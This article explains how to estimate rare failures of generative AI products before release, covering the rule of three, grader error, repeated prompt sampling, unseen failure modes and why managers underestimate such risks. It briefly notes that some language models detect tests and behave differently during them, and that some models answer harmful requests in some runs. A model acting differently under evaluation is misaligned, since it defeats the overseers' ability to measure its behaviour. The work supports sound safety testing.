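# Foreseeing rare failures of generative AI products before release: methods, evidence and cost

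## What a rare failure is and why scale matters

A generative AI product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is software that produces new text, images or other material in response to a user's request. Before releasing a product, its makers test it on a set of inputs and correct the failures they find. Some failures are so infrequent that this testing misses them, yet they occur every day once millions of people use the product. Managers have to foresee these failures, or at least decide how much effort to spend looking for them, before anyone has seen one.

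### How a model produces text

At the core of a chatbot sits a large language model. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe it as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that might come next. Strictly, the probabilities attach to tokens, the chunks into which the software cuts text; one token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and draws again, until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write in essentially this form:

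P(response | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(x_T | prompt, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the response, and the prompt is the text the user sent. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so one improbable token early in a response can change everything that follows.

Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different responses. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At zero the software takes the most likely token every time, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. The responses can differ in substance as well as wording. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) cites earlier findings that models often refuse a harmful request in one run and answer it in another. Broadwater then ran about 90 safety prompts repeatedly on several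 models, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores on a conventional test, which ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, could differ substantially in how often they failed under this repeated testing. Some of that difference may come from the higher temperatures rather than the extra runs, but products often run at such temperatures in normal use.

Training explains why the remaining failures are rare. Chatterji and colleagues describe a first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In the second stage, developers train it towards good responses and away from harmful ones. According to Dorman and colleagues, many models frequently produce undesirable text after the first stage, and the later training makes such text improbable but does not rule it out. The better the second stage works, the less likely testers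 are to find the remaining failures by trying the product out.

### Why testers cannot list every case

A payroll software tester works from a specification that defines which inputs the program accepts and the correct output for each. There are too many possible salaries to test them all, but the tester can group them into bands that the program treats alike and check a few from each, especially near the boundaries.

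A text box accepts any message, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible messages of just 20 tokens (50,000^20). Nearly all of these are gibberish that nobody will type, but no specification separates them from the messages people will send. Ye and colleagues (2023), whose work Broadwater reviews, also found that paraphrasing a prompt or adding a little noise to it can change the output a great deal, so checking a few examples from each band of inputs gives much less assurance than it does for payroll.

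People send ChatGPT a wide variety of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts them into 53 categories and reports that over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), 7.8% of messages concern images and other media. A team that tests mostly with typed questions in English leaves much of this range untested.

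The payroll tester also has a right answer to compare against. Thousands of different letters of apology would be acceptable, though, and an unacceptable letter may differ from an acceptable one by a single word. Testing these letters therefore requires a grader, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure.

Graders vary widely. Dorman and colleagues used a readability formula to measure how often a small model trained on children's stories wrote something very hard to read. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) score each response, typically with another trained model, and count every response at or above a chosen threshold as a failure. Broadwater's judge assigns each response to a category, and every category except "safe and coherent" counts as a failure, including gibberish. Changing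 the threshold or the categories changes the number of failures, even if the product stays the same.

### What could go wrong, how often, and how badly

A failure mode is a distinct way a product can go wrong, such as inventing a refund policy. Its failure rate is the share of responses or conversations in which it occurs. The two rates can differ because a conversation can contain several responses. If each response independently has a one in a million chance of failing, a conversation with ten responses has about a one in 100,000 chance of containing a failure.

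A manager deciding whether to release a product needs to know what could go wrong, how often it will, and how much harm it will do. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A list of failure modes doesn't show how often each one occurs. A failure rate can be measured only for a failure mode that someone has already described, because the grader has to know what to look for. A rate also doesn't measure harm. Broadwater's count treats a meaningless response and a dangerous one as one failure each, which is reasonable for measuring reliability. Estimating harm requires working out who will receive the response and what they are likely to do with it.

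None of the usual methods can by itself find failure modes, assess their severity and estimate how often they occur. Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, mostly finds failure modes. Scenario analysis, in which people reason about how harm could arise but don't run the system, can also address severity. Statistical sampling estimates how often a known failure mode occurs. Replaying past conversations through a new model estimates this on inputs that resemble real use, and may also reveal failures that nobody had thought of.

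The choice of method also depends on the tester's access to the model. Black-box access lets the tester only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough for Broadwater's repeated prompting. White-box access also lets the tester read or change the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or its probabilities for each next token. Liu and colleagues rely on white-box access because they read the model's internal state partway through a response to judge which beginnings are likely to end in a failure. The developer that trained a model has this access, but a company that builds a product on somebody else's model often does not.

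### Volume times rate

The arithmetic that connects a failure rate to what happens after release is short:

expected failures = volume × failure rate

Volume and rate must use the same unit, so if the rate is per response, volume must be counted in responses rather than conversations.

The best public count of ChatGPT messages comes from inside OpenAI. Chatterji and colleagues report an average of 2.627 billion messages a day on consumer plans in the week to 26 June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. If we round this to 2.5 billion and assume one response to each message, a failure that occurs once in a million responses happens 2,500 times a day.

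The volume has grown since. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT rockets to 700M weekly users ahead of GPT-5 launch* reported more than 3 billion daily messages in August 2025. In *OpenAI*, a later interview with the ChatGPT product lead Adam Fry, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 700 million in July 2025. If each user still sends about 26 messages a week, as in July 2025, ChatGPT receives about 4.4 billion messages a day, and a one-in-a-million failure occurs about 4,400 times a day. These figures are extrapolated from user numbers, and habits may well have changed.

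Few products have such volumes, but rare failures also matter at smaller ones. A hypothetical letter-drafting assistant handles 2 million conversations a month for the staff of the firms that buy it. Once in 100,000 conversations, it adds a refund promise that the letter's sender never made. The expected number of these failures is 2,000,000 × 1/100,000, or 20 a month, though a manager who tried a few hundred letters before release would almost certainly have seen none.

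| Failure rate | Letter assistant (2 million conversations a month) | ChatGPT (2.5 billion messages a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 a month | 2.5 million a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 a month | 25,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 a month | 2,500 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in about four years | 25 a day |

The monthly count of refund promises averages 20. If the failures are independent, it will fall between 12 and 29 in about 95 months out of 100, so a month with 13 followed by one with 27 is not evidence that the product has changed. How serious 20 failures are depends on the amounts promised in the letters. Together, the firms stand to lose about $800 a month if the typical promise concerns a $40 order, and $800,000 if it concerns a $40,000 contract.

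The formula needs an accurate rate, but a rate measured on test inputs applies to real use only if the test inputs resemble real ones. They often don't, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. A manager can also multiply a correct rate by the wrong volume. If the assistant invents refunds only in replies to complaints, and the testers measured the rate on complaints alone, the correct volume is the number of complaints. Using all 2 million conversations would overstate the problem.

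### Two sources of rarity

A failure can be rare because the input that causes it is rare, or because an ordinary input causes it only once in a great many samples. Both possibilities appear in a fuller expression for the failure rate:

failure rate = sum over all inputs of (share of use with that input) × (probability that the input produces the failure)

The second factor is the elicitation probability: the chance that one fixed input produces the failure when the model is sampled.

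In the letter assistant, unusual inputs or sampling alone could produce 20 letters a month that contain a refund promise. Suppose that in 20 of the 2 million monthly conversations, the user pastes in an old email thread containing another company's refund terms, and the assistant copies them into the letter every time. The elicitation probability is then 1 for those threads and 0 for everything else. Now suppose the cause is sampling alone. A letter of 300 tokens takes 300 random draws. If each draw has a one in 30 million chance of picking a token that starts a refund promise, then about one letter in 100,000 will contain one, whatever the user asked for, which also comes to about 20 a month.

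Testers will never find the problem with pasted threads by running more ordinary requests. Somebody has to think of trying a pasted thread, or find one in a record of real use. Engineers can then reproduce the failure on demand and check whether their correction works. Any request can serve as a test for the failure caused by random draws, but testers may need to generate hundreds of thousands of letters to see it. It is also hard to confirm after a customer complains, because when a support engineer runs the same request again, the new letter will usually be fine and the complaint will look like a misunderstanding.

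Researchers have tended to study one source of rare failures at a time. According to Dorman and colleagues, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated the probability that a model produces a single rare token as the prompt varies. Dorman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and study the rare responses among its many possible completions.

A failure can depend on both a rare input and a rare output. A certain kind of complaint might turn up in one conversation in 1,000 and lead to an invented refund one time in 100, which again makes one in 100,000 overall. A tester who included such a complaint but ran it only once would have a 99% chance of seeing a letter with no invented refund. Broadwater objects to safety benchmarks that try each prompt once or a few times for the same reason, because a model that refuses a harmful request on the first run and complies on some later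 ones gets the same score as a model that always refuses.

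## What a clean test result proves

Suppose the makers of the letter assistant run 3,000 test conversations before release, and none of the letters contains an invented refund promise. A product that never invents refund promises would pass this test, but one that goes on to invent 20 a month would usually pass it too.

### The rule of three

Call the failure rate per conversation p. A single conversation then has a probability of 1 − p of going well. If the conversations are independent, so that a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in the next, the probability that all n of them go well is

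P(no failure in n tests) = (1 − p)^n

For p = 1/100,000 and n = 3,000, this is 0.97, so the test misses the failure 97% of the time.

A manager with a clean result in hand wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3, or

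95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. By the same equation, a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once requires about 3/p tests, where p is the failure rate. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations therefore requires about 300,000 tests, and 100,000 tests would have a 37% chance of missing it.

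| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that bound (2 million conversations) | Chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 97% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 74% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 5% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 2 | almost 0 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% confidence level means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the manager had reason to believe before the test.

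*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, applies the same arithmetic to about 100,000 public conversations replayed with newer models. A failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

Smaller samples often cannot show whether a correction worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to write a secure comparison of two secret codes, then sampled 2,000 responses from the original model and 2,000 from the corrected one. Typically neither set contained a failure. This put an upper limit of about 0.15% on each model's failure rate, but did not show whether the extra training had helped. Establishing that it had helped took a few hundred thousand samples.

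A published result of 0% is even harder to interpret without the number of tests, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out. There may also have been some failures, because any rate below 0.05% becomes 0.0% when rounded to one decimal place. For the letter assistant, such a rate could mean nearly 1,000 bad letters a month.

Clean results still have some value, but less when the failure is rarer. Kaur calculates how well a clean test distinguishes a given failure rate from one half as high. A manager who initially thinks rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should be about 93% confident in the lower one after a clean test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises that confidence only from 50% to 56%. Kaur also calculates that if a developer can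 run at most 100,000 tests, a clean result cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate once the higher one is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The rate of the refund failure is just below that threshold.

### When the grader makes more mistakes than the product

So far we have assumed that the grader makes no mistakes. Now suppose the team runs 300,000 conversations and three of the letters contain an invented refund. The grader is another model, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses.

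real failures flagged = 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

false alarms = 299,997 × 0.001 ≈ 300

If a test of 300,000 outputs contains three real failures and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the good outputs, there will be about 300 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the flags will be real. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of about one in 1,000, roughly a hundred times too high. Subtracting the 300 expected false alarms does not help much, because their number typically varies by about 17 either way by chance, which is far more than the three real failures. If the grader's false-alarm rate is really 0.11%, there will be about 30 more false alarms.

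A person can read all 303 flagged letters and discard the false alarms, but this won't find the failures that the grader missed. For a 95% chance of flagging at least one real failure, testers need 300,000 conversations if the grader catches every failure, about 333,000 if it catches 90%, and 3 million if it catches only 10%. To measure the share it catches, they need examples of the failure, and they may have none before release.

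The rule of three also applies to a grader's false-alarm rate. To show that a grader wrongly flags fewer than one good response in 100,000, testers have to give it about 300,000 good responses and get no flags. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, as their grader, and treated one flag in 100,000 conversations as a rate of 0.001%. That reading is sound only if the grader raises far fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 responses.

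The problem nearly disappears when ordinary software can recognise the failure. In the experiment by Reichherzer and colleagues, a parser searched the model's code for an insecure comparison, which can be written in only a few ways. A promise of a refund is harder for such software to recognise because it can be worded in many more ways.

### What the bound assumes

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the tests are independent. Testers often break this condition without noticing, by running the same prompts many times. Broadwater generated 9,000 responses from each model, but from only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been clean, the bound on the failure rate for those prompts would have been about one in 3,000. For a failure that only unusual inputs cause, such as the pasted email thread, the experiment would have amounted to 90 tests, and the bound on the share of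 such inputs would have been about one in 30.

Repetition is still useful for failures caused by sampling. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of responses even at temperature zero. But a team should not use the total number of responses in the rule of three unless it knows which source of rarity it is testing for. Published counts can hide repeated attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* describes one result in which Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and another in which Google counted a task as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither figure can be used as a number of independent tests.

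The test inputs must also resemble those in real use, or the team will miss failures like the one with pasted threads, however many tests it runs. Some language models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Kaur notes that the results then all depend on a single event, the model's detection of the test, so running more of the same tests adds little.

Finally, the bound applies to one definition of failure. Broadwater recalculated the expected number of incidents under a narrow, a medium and a broad definition. Only the broad one counts gibberish, which made up 6.10% of the responses from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and almost none from Google's Gemma. Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of its responses, which the narrow definition doesn't count as failures. When a manager compares the two models, the choice of definition therefore partly determines which one looks better.

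### Failure modes that nobody has described

Testers also come across failures that they were not looking for, and these contain some information about the ones they have not met yet. The statistician I. J. Good published a way of using it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next conversation will contain a failure mode not yet seen is

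unseen probability ≈ (failure modes seen exactly once) / (conversations read)

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the letter assistant's conversations and record every failure. They find nine letters with the wrong date, six addressed to the wrong person, three in the wrong language, two that break off halfway, and five other kinds of failure that each occur once. The five that occur once give an estimate of 5/10,000, or one in 2,000, for the share of all conversations with a kind of failure not on the reviewers' list. At 2 million conversations a month, the firm should expect about 1,000 of these each month.

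To see why this works, suppose someone has read all but one of the 10,000 conversations and is then shown the remaining one. A wrong date would not surprise them, because they have already seen eight, but any of the five oddities would. Five of the 10,000 conversations would therefore surprise someone who had read all the others, so the next conversation should have about a 5 in 10,000 chance of being a surprise too.

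An estimate based on only five failures that each occurred once is rough, and the true figure could be twice as high. The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort failures, since finer categories produce more that occur only once. If no failure occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. It is safer to keep the list of known failures unchanged and read a new batch of conversations. If 10,000 new conversations contain no failure outside the list, the rule of three applies to all unlisted failures as if they were a single failure mode, and the upper bound on their combined rate is three in 10,000.

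Either figure limits the combined frequency of all unseen failure modes, so no single mode can be more frequent than that. But the calculation uses only counts and doesn't measure harm. For example, the unseen failures might include a letter that commits a client to a ruinous contract, which happens once in 10 million conversations and costs $10 million each time. That failure would account for one five-thousandth of the estimated unseen probability, but its expected cost would be $2 million a month. If the other thousand or so unseen failures each month were formatting errors that cost a dollar each to fix, they would cost about $1,000 in total.

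The reviewers also have to recognise failures that haven't been described to them, so a grader with a fixed checklist is no use here. For one part of their study, Sheahan and Carroll took a more open approach. They gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the responses of 15 models to 10,000 prompts and asked it to report and describe any behaviour it judged misaligned. A team could sort these descriptions into failure modes and count the ones that occur once, but the count would leave out any problem the grader missed.

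### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers in older fields reached the limits of testing long ago. The most often quoted requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, began with the same formula, (1 − p)^n. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, they calculated that testers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

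As a shortcut, engineers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. For one experimental program, the trend implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after a long test without failures. If that person starts with no relevant knowledge, and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

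t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another clean period as long as the first is therefore only 50%. If the letter assistant has handled 3,000 conversations cleanly, the formula gives a chance of about 0.15% that all 2 million conversations in the following month will go well. Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also work through a case with prior beliefs. They find that an observer can conclude after 1,000 clean hours that a system will probably last a million hours only if the observer thought this almost 50% likely before the test, so the test contributes very little to the conclusion.

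*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, makes the corresponding calculation for driverless cars, using miles. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take the same fleet 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Reported crashes of any kind are much more common, so the fleet could show that its crash rate was no higher than the human rate with 1.6 million crash-free miles, or about a month of driving.

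These times depend heavily on the number of cars. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and expects widespread deployment to be the true test. Deployment has roughly served as the test so far. In 2024, Waymo's cars drove 20.9 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles, according to company reports cited by IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers. The total is about a seventh of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and the service was already open to the public.

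### What carries over to generative models

The formula also applies to language models, and in one respect it fits them better, because repeating an input can reveal something new about a model but seldom does with conventional software.

The impossibly long test times mostly do not apply to language models. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. Language models resemble this exception because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. The target failure rate may also be less strict. A test of 300,000 conversations is large, but far more practical than a million years of flying. Testing for one failure in a billion responses would still be very difficult, because a clean test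 would need 3 billion responses, more than ChatGPT sent in a day in mid-2025.

When tests are easy to run, the difficulty shifts to judging the results. Butler and Finelli had already remarked that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Revisiting their own argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the trustworthiness of whatever judges the results then becomes one of the limits. They also denied having set a fixed number beyond which testing fails, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. A fatal crash is easy to recognise, so judging results is hardly a problem for the mileage calculation, but it may be the main problem for generated text.

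All these calculations hold only if the product stays the same, and generative products often change. Developers retrain the model, vendors rewrite its instructions, and new groups of customers arrive with different requests. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can show that it has not. Strictly, 300,000 clean conversations are evidence only about the version that produced them, and how much of that evidence still applies after an update is a matter of judgement.

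### Evidence from outside the test

Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody should begin from complete ignorance, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Their method needs only a partial statement of belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is already below some strict goal. Many detailed beliefs fit such a statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the system. When the test produces no failures, the least favourable belief is that the rate is either exactly at the goal or only just too high.

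If we are already 90% confident that a driverless fleet is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the required test distance falls from 275 million miles to about 69 million. The same formula applies to the letter assistant. If the team is 90% confident that the assistant invents refunds less than once in 10 million conversations, it needs about 75,000 clean tests instead of 300,000 to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. If the team starts only 50% confident, it needs almost all 300,000.

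The saving from the prior belief also disappears if testing finds a failure. With one failure, the team needs more than 540,000 conversations, compared with about 470,000 under the ordinary calculation with no prior belief. A failure would be very unlikely if the product met the strict goal, so finding one is strong evidence against the belief that it does.

The 90% therefore needs a good justification. A vendor might point to its record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n earlier projects, someone with no other knowledge should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the vendor would have to show that eight earlier products all met the same strict goal and that the new one is similar enough for a fair comparison, which few vendors of generative products could do.

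Knowing how a system is built is more promising. Zhao and colleagues note that driverless cars usually include simple safety mechanisms, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A letter assistant could have a separate checker to block refund promises that aren't in the sender's notes. Suppose the model invents a refund in one letter in 1,000, and the checker misses one invented refund in 100. If the two fail independently, one letter in 100,000 will go out with an invented refund, and the team can estimate each rate with a few thousand tests or fewer.

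The model and the checker may well not fail independently. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the model invents a refund in one letter per 1,000, and the checker misses half of these because the same wording misleads both, then one letter in 2,000 reaches a customer with an invented refund. To rule this out, the team has to test the checker on the model's own failures. By the rule of three, the checker has to catch all of about 300 failures to show that it misses no more than one in 100. Collecting that many means generating about 300,000 letters, unless the team can make the model fail more often than it does in use.

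## Why managers underestimate rare harms

The manager of the letter assistant may try it a few hundred times before release and never see it invent a refund promise. If she then underestimates the risk, it may be because she ran too few trials to reveal it, misjudged the information she had, or had reasons at work not to look. A larger test would help if she lacked information, but it would do little if her promotion depended on releasing the product on time.

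The evidence comes from experiments on judgement and from interviews and surveys in the industry. In an experiment, psychologists control what each group of participants learns, so they can tell whether different information leads to different choices. But the participants are often students choosing between small gambles, and the percentages measured in these experiments don't apply to managers. Interviews and surveys reach people who work with generative products, but rely on what those people notice and are willing to report.

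### Too few trials

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel three of six problems each, and every problem was a choice between two options. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from the option behind that button. These students could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing one option to play for real money.

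Four of the six problems offered a gamble against a certain gain or loss:

| Choice (in points) | Rare outcome | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or lose 3 for certain | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or win 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
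| 80% chance of winning 4, or win 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |

The first row most resembles a manager's decision about whether to pay for a precaution. In that problem, twice as many students risked the large loss after sampling as after reading the odds. In all six problems, students who sampled gave the rare outcome less weight than those who read the odds, whether that outcome was good or bad. The two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

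The students who sampled typically clicked only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and on average 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who saw that loss less often than expected gambled, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that these short searches explain almost the whole result, because people judge their experience well but have too little of it. If 100 people each try a gamble with a 2.5% chance of a prize eight times, about 82 of them will never see the prize, and ignoring a prize they don't know about is hardly a bias. Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched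 what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory, a standard model in which people give small probabilities too much weight, predicted 40% of choices from the true probabilities and 63% from the students' own estimates.

A manager learns even less from trials about a rare failure. If 1,000 managers each tried the letter assistant 300 times, about 997 would never see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 letters. The other three would each see one failure in 300 letters and, if they judged by that rate alone, would think the failure more than 300 times as common as it is. The average of all 1,000 estimates would be about right, but nearly every manager would have underestimated the risk.

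Managers may also lack the information they need to decide what to test. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs in several countries. One interviewee complained that he could not find out what biases or safety rules had gone into the models he used. Another said that many people did not know what to test, or how a product that uses AI might harm anyone. In the survey, 77% said that they or their team were unclear about what responsible use of generative AI looks like. Managers are unlikely to test for a failure they cannot imagine, though the survey question covered far more than rare failures.

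### Misjudging the evidence

Later research leaves more room for errors of judgement than Fox and Hadar did. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They agree with Fox and Hadar that small samples are the largest cause of the difference. In 36% of cases, people who decided for themselves when to stop sampling had missed at least one possible outcome. But in five of the six problems with enough data, people who had seen outcomes at very nearly their true frequencies still gave the rare outcome less weight than people who had read the odds.

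This remaining difference need not be a mistake. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that stated odds and a sample support different degrees of confidence. One loss in ten draws gives only a rough estimate of the probability, so someone who has seen that sample might reasonably choose differently from someone who has been told the chance of a loss is 10%.

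The difference also depends on whether one of the options is certain. Wulff and colleagues found a gap of about 20 percentage points when one was, but on one of their two measures the gap almost disappeared when both options were risky. Managers seldom have a certain option, since delaying a release also carries risks, so the 20-point figure may overstate the problem for them. The original experiment also counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and its rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5%, which is 2,500 times as common as a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

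A manager might also give too much weight to the last few weeks, in which a rare failure is unlikely to have occurred. Hertwig and colleagues found some support for this. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. However, of 21 studies Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found that recent draws counted for more, nine found no such effect and two found the opposite.

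Experiments on near-misses give stronger reason to suspect that managers misjudge risk. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) define a near-miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. Suppose that during a pilot of the letter assistant, a clerk happens to reread a letter and deletes an invented refund promise before sending it. No customer complains, and the manager records the pilot as a success. But if the pilot covered 3,000 letters, one invented promise suggests a failure rate of about one in 3,000, or nearly 700 such promises a month at full volume.

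In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings for the near-miss and the success, but significantly different ratings for the failure.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near-misses change people's later decisions. In one experiment, both groups received data on failures, but only one also read about near-misses. Across these experiments, people who knew of near-misses chose the riskier option more often because they felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager could therefore know the correct failure rate and still feel comfortable releasing the product.

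Some of this comfort may be justified. The clerk's correction is evidence that the assistant makes errors and that clerks catch them, though one catch is little help in estimating how many they would miss. The effect of a near-miss also depends on how people interpret it. In studies of responses to hurricanes and to storms threatening oil rigs, Tinsley and colleagues found that people underestimated later danger when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen.

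### Reasons not to look

Managers may also avoid information they could have had. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to red-teaming of generative AI. The interviewees included red-teamers inside companies and at outside contractors, engineers who red-teamed alongside their main job, university researchers and one product manager.

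Many of them described testing that came too late to change much. Eleven said red-teaming started after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive rework and a missed launch date. One red-teamer recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another, who tested a virtual fitting app for clothes and make-up, mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

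The clearest case concerned weather-forecasting software. The red team made the system produce false disaster reports, which the leaders at first considered using for publicity. The team also got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it lay in the system's design. This was a security flaw rather than a rare random failure, but the leaders did not stop the team out of ignorance, because the team had already shown them what was wrong.

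Red teams were also small. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One participant said companies trying to catch up with the market leaders cared mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their user traffic.

Some organisations tested only what a regulator might check. At a social media company, a red-teamer and his colleagues divided a list of keywords between them and discussed nothing beyond it. Such a list covers only failures that somebody has already described. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the least compliant but would "aim to be the second least", because regulators were unlikely to single out a company for violations that were common in the industry.

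One exception was a team testing an AI system for psychological therapy, which contacted test users who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The team saw this as a duty to people who were helping with the test.

These accounts show that managers sometimes discourage testing or resist its results, but 17 interviews cannot establish how often. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. Most of what the study reports about managers comes from the people who tested their products, so it may leave out managers' reasons, such as why one boss wanted the defenders to win.

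Several product managers interviewed by Smith and colleagues described similar pressures. One said that promotions were closely tied to shipping products, so anyone who blocks a release without offering a way forward also blocks somebody's promotion. Another assumed that, because so many teams are involved before a launch, his colleagues must already have approved the tool as responsible. If every team assumes this, nobody checks, even though no one has decided to ignore the risk.

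Smith and colleagues found that product managers saw themselves more as guardrails, applying standards that senior leaders had set, than as gatekeepers who decide whether a product is released. Earlier research had portrayed them as gatekeepers. A manager who sees the role as applying leaders' standards may notice a risk and still feel unable to delay a release to investigate it.

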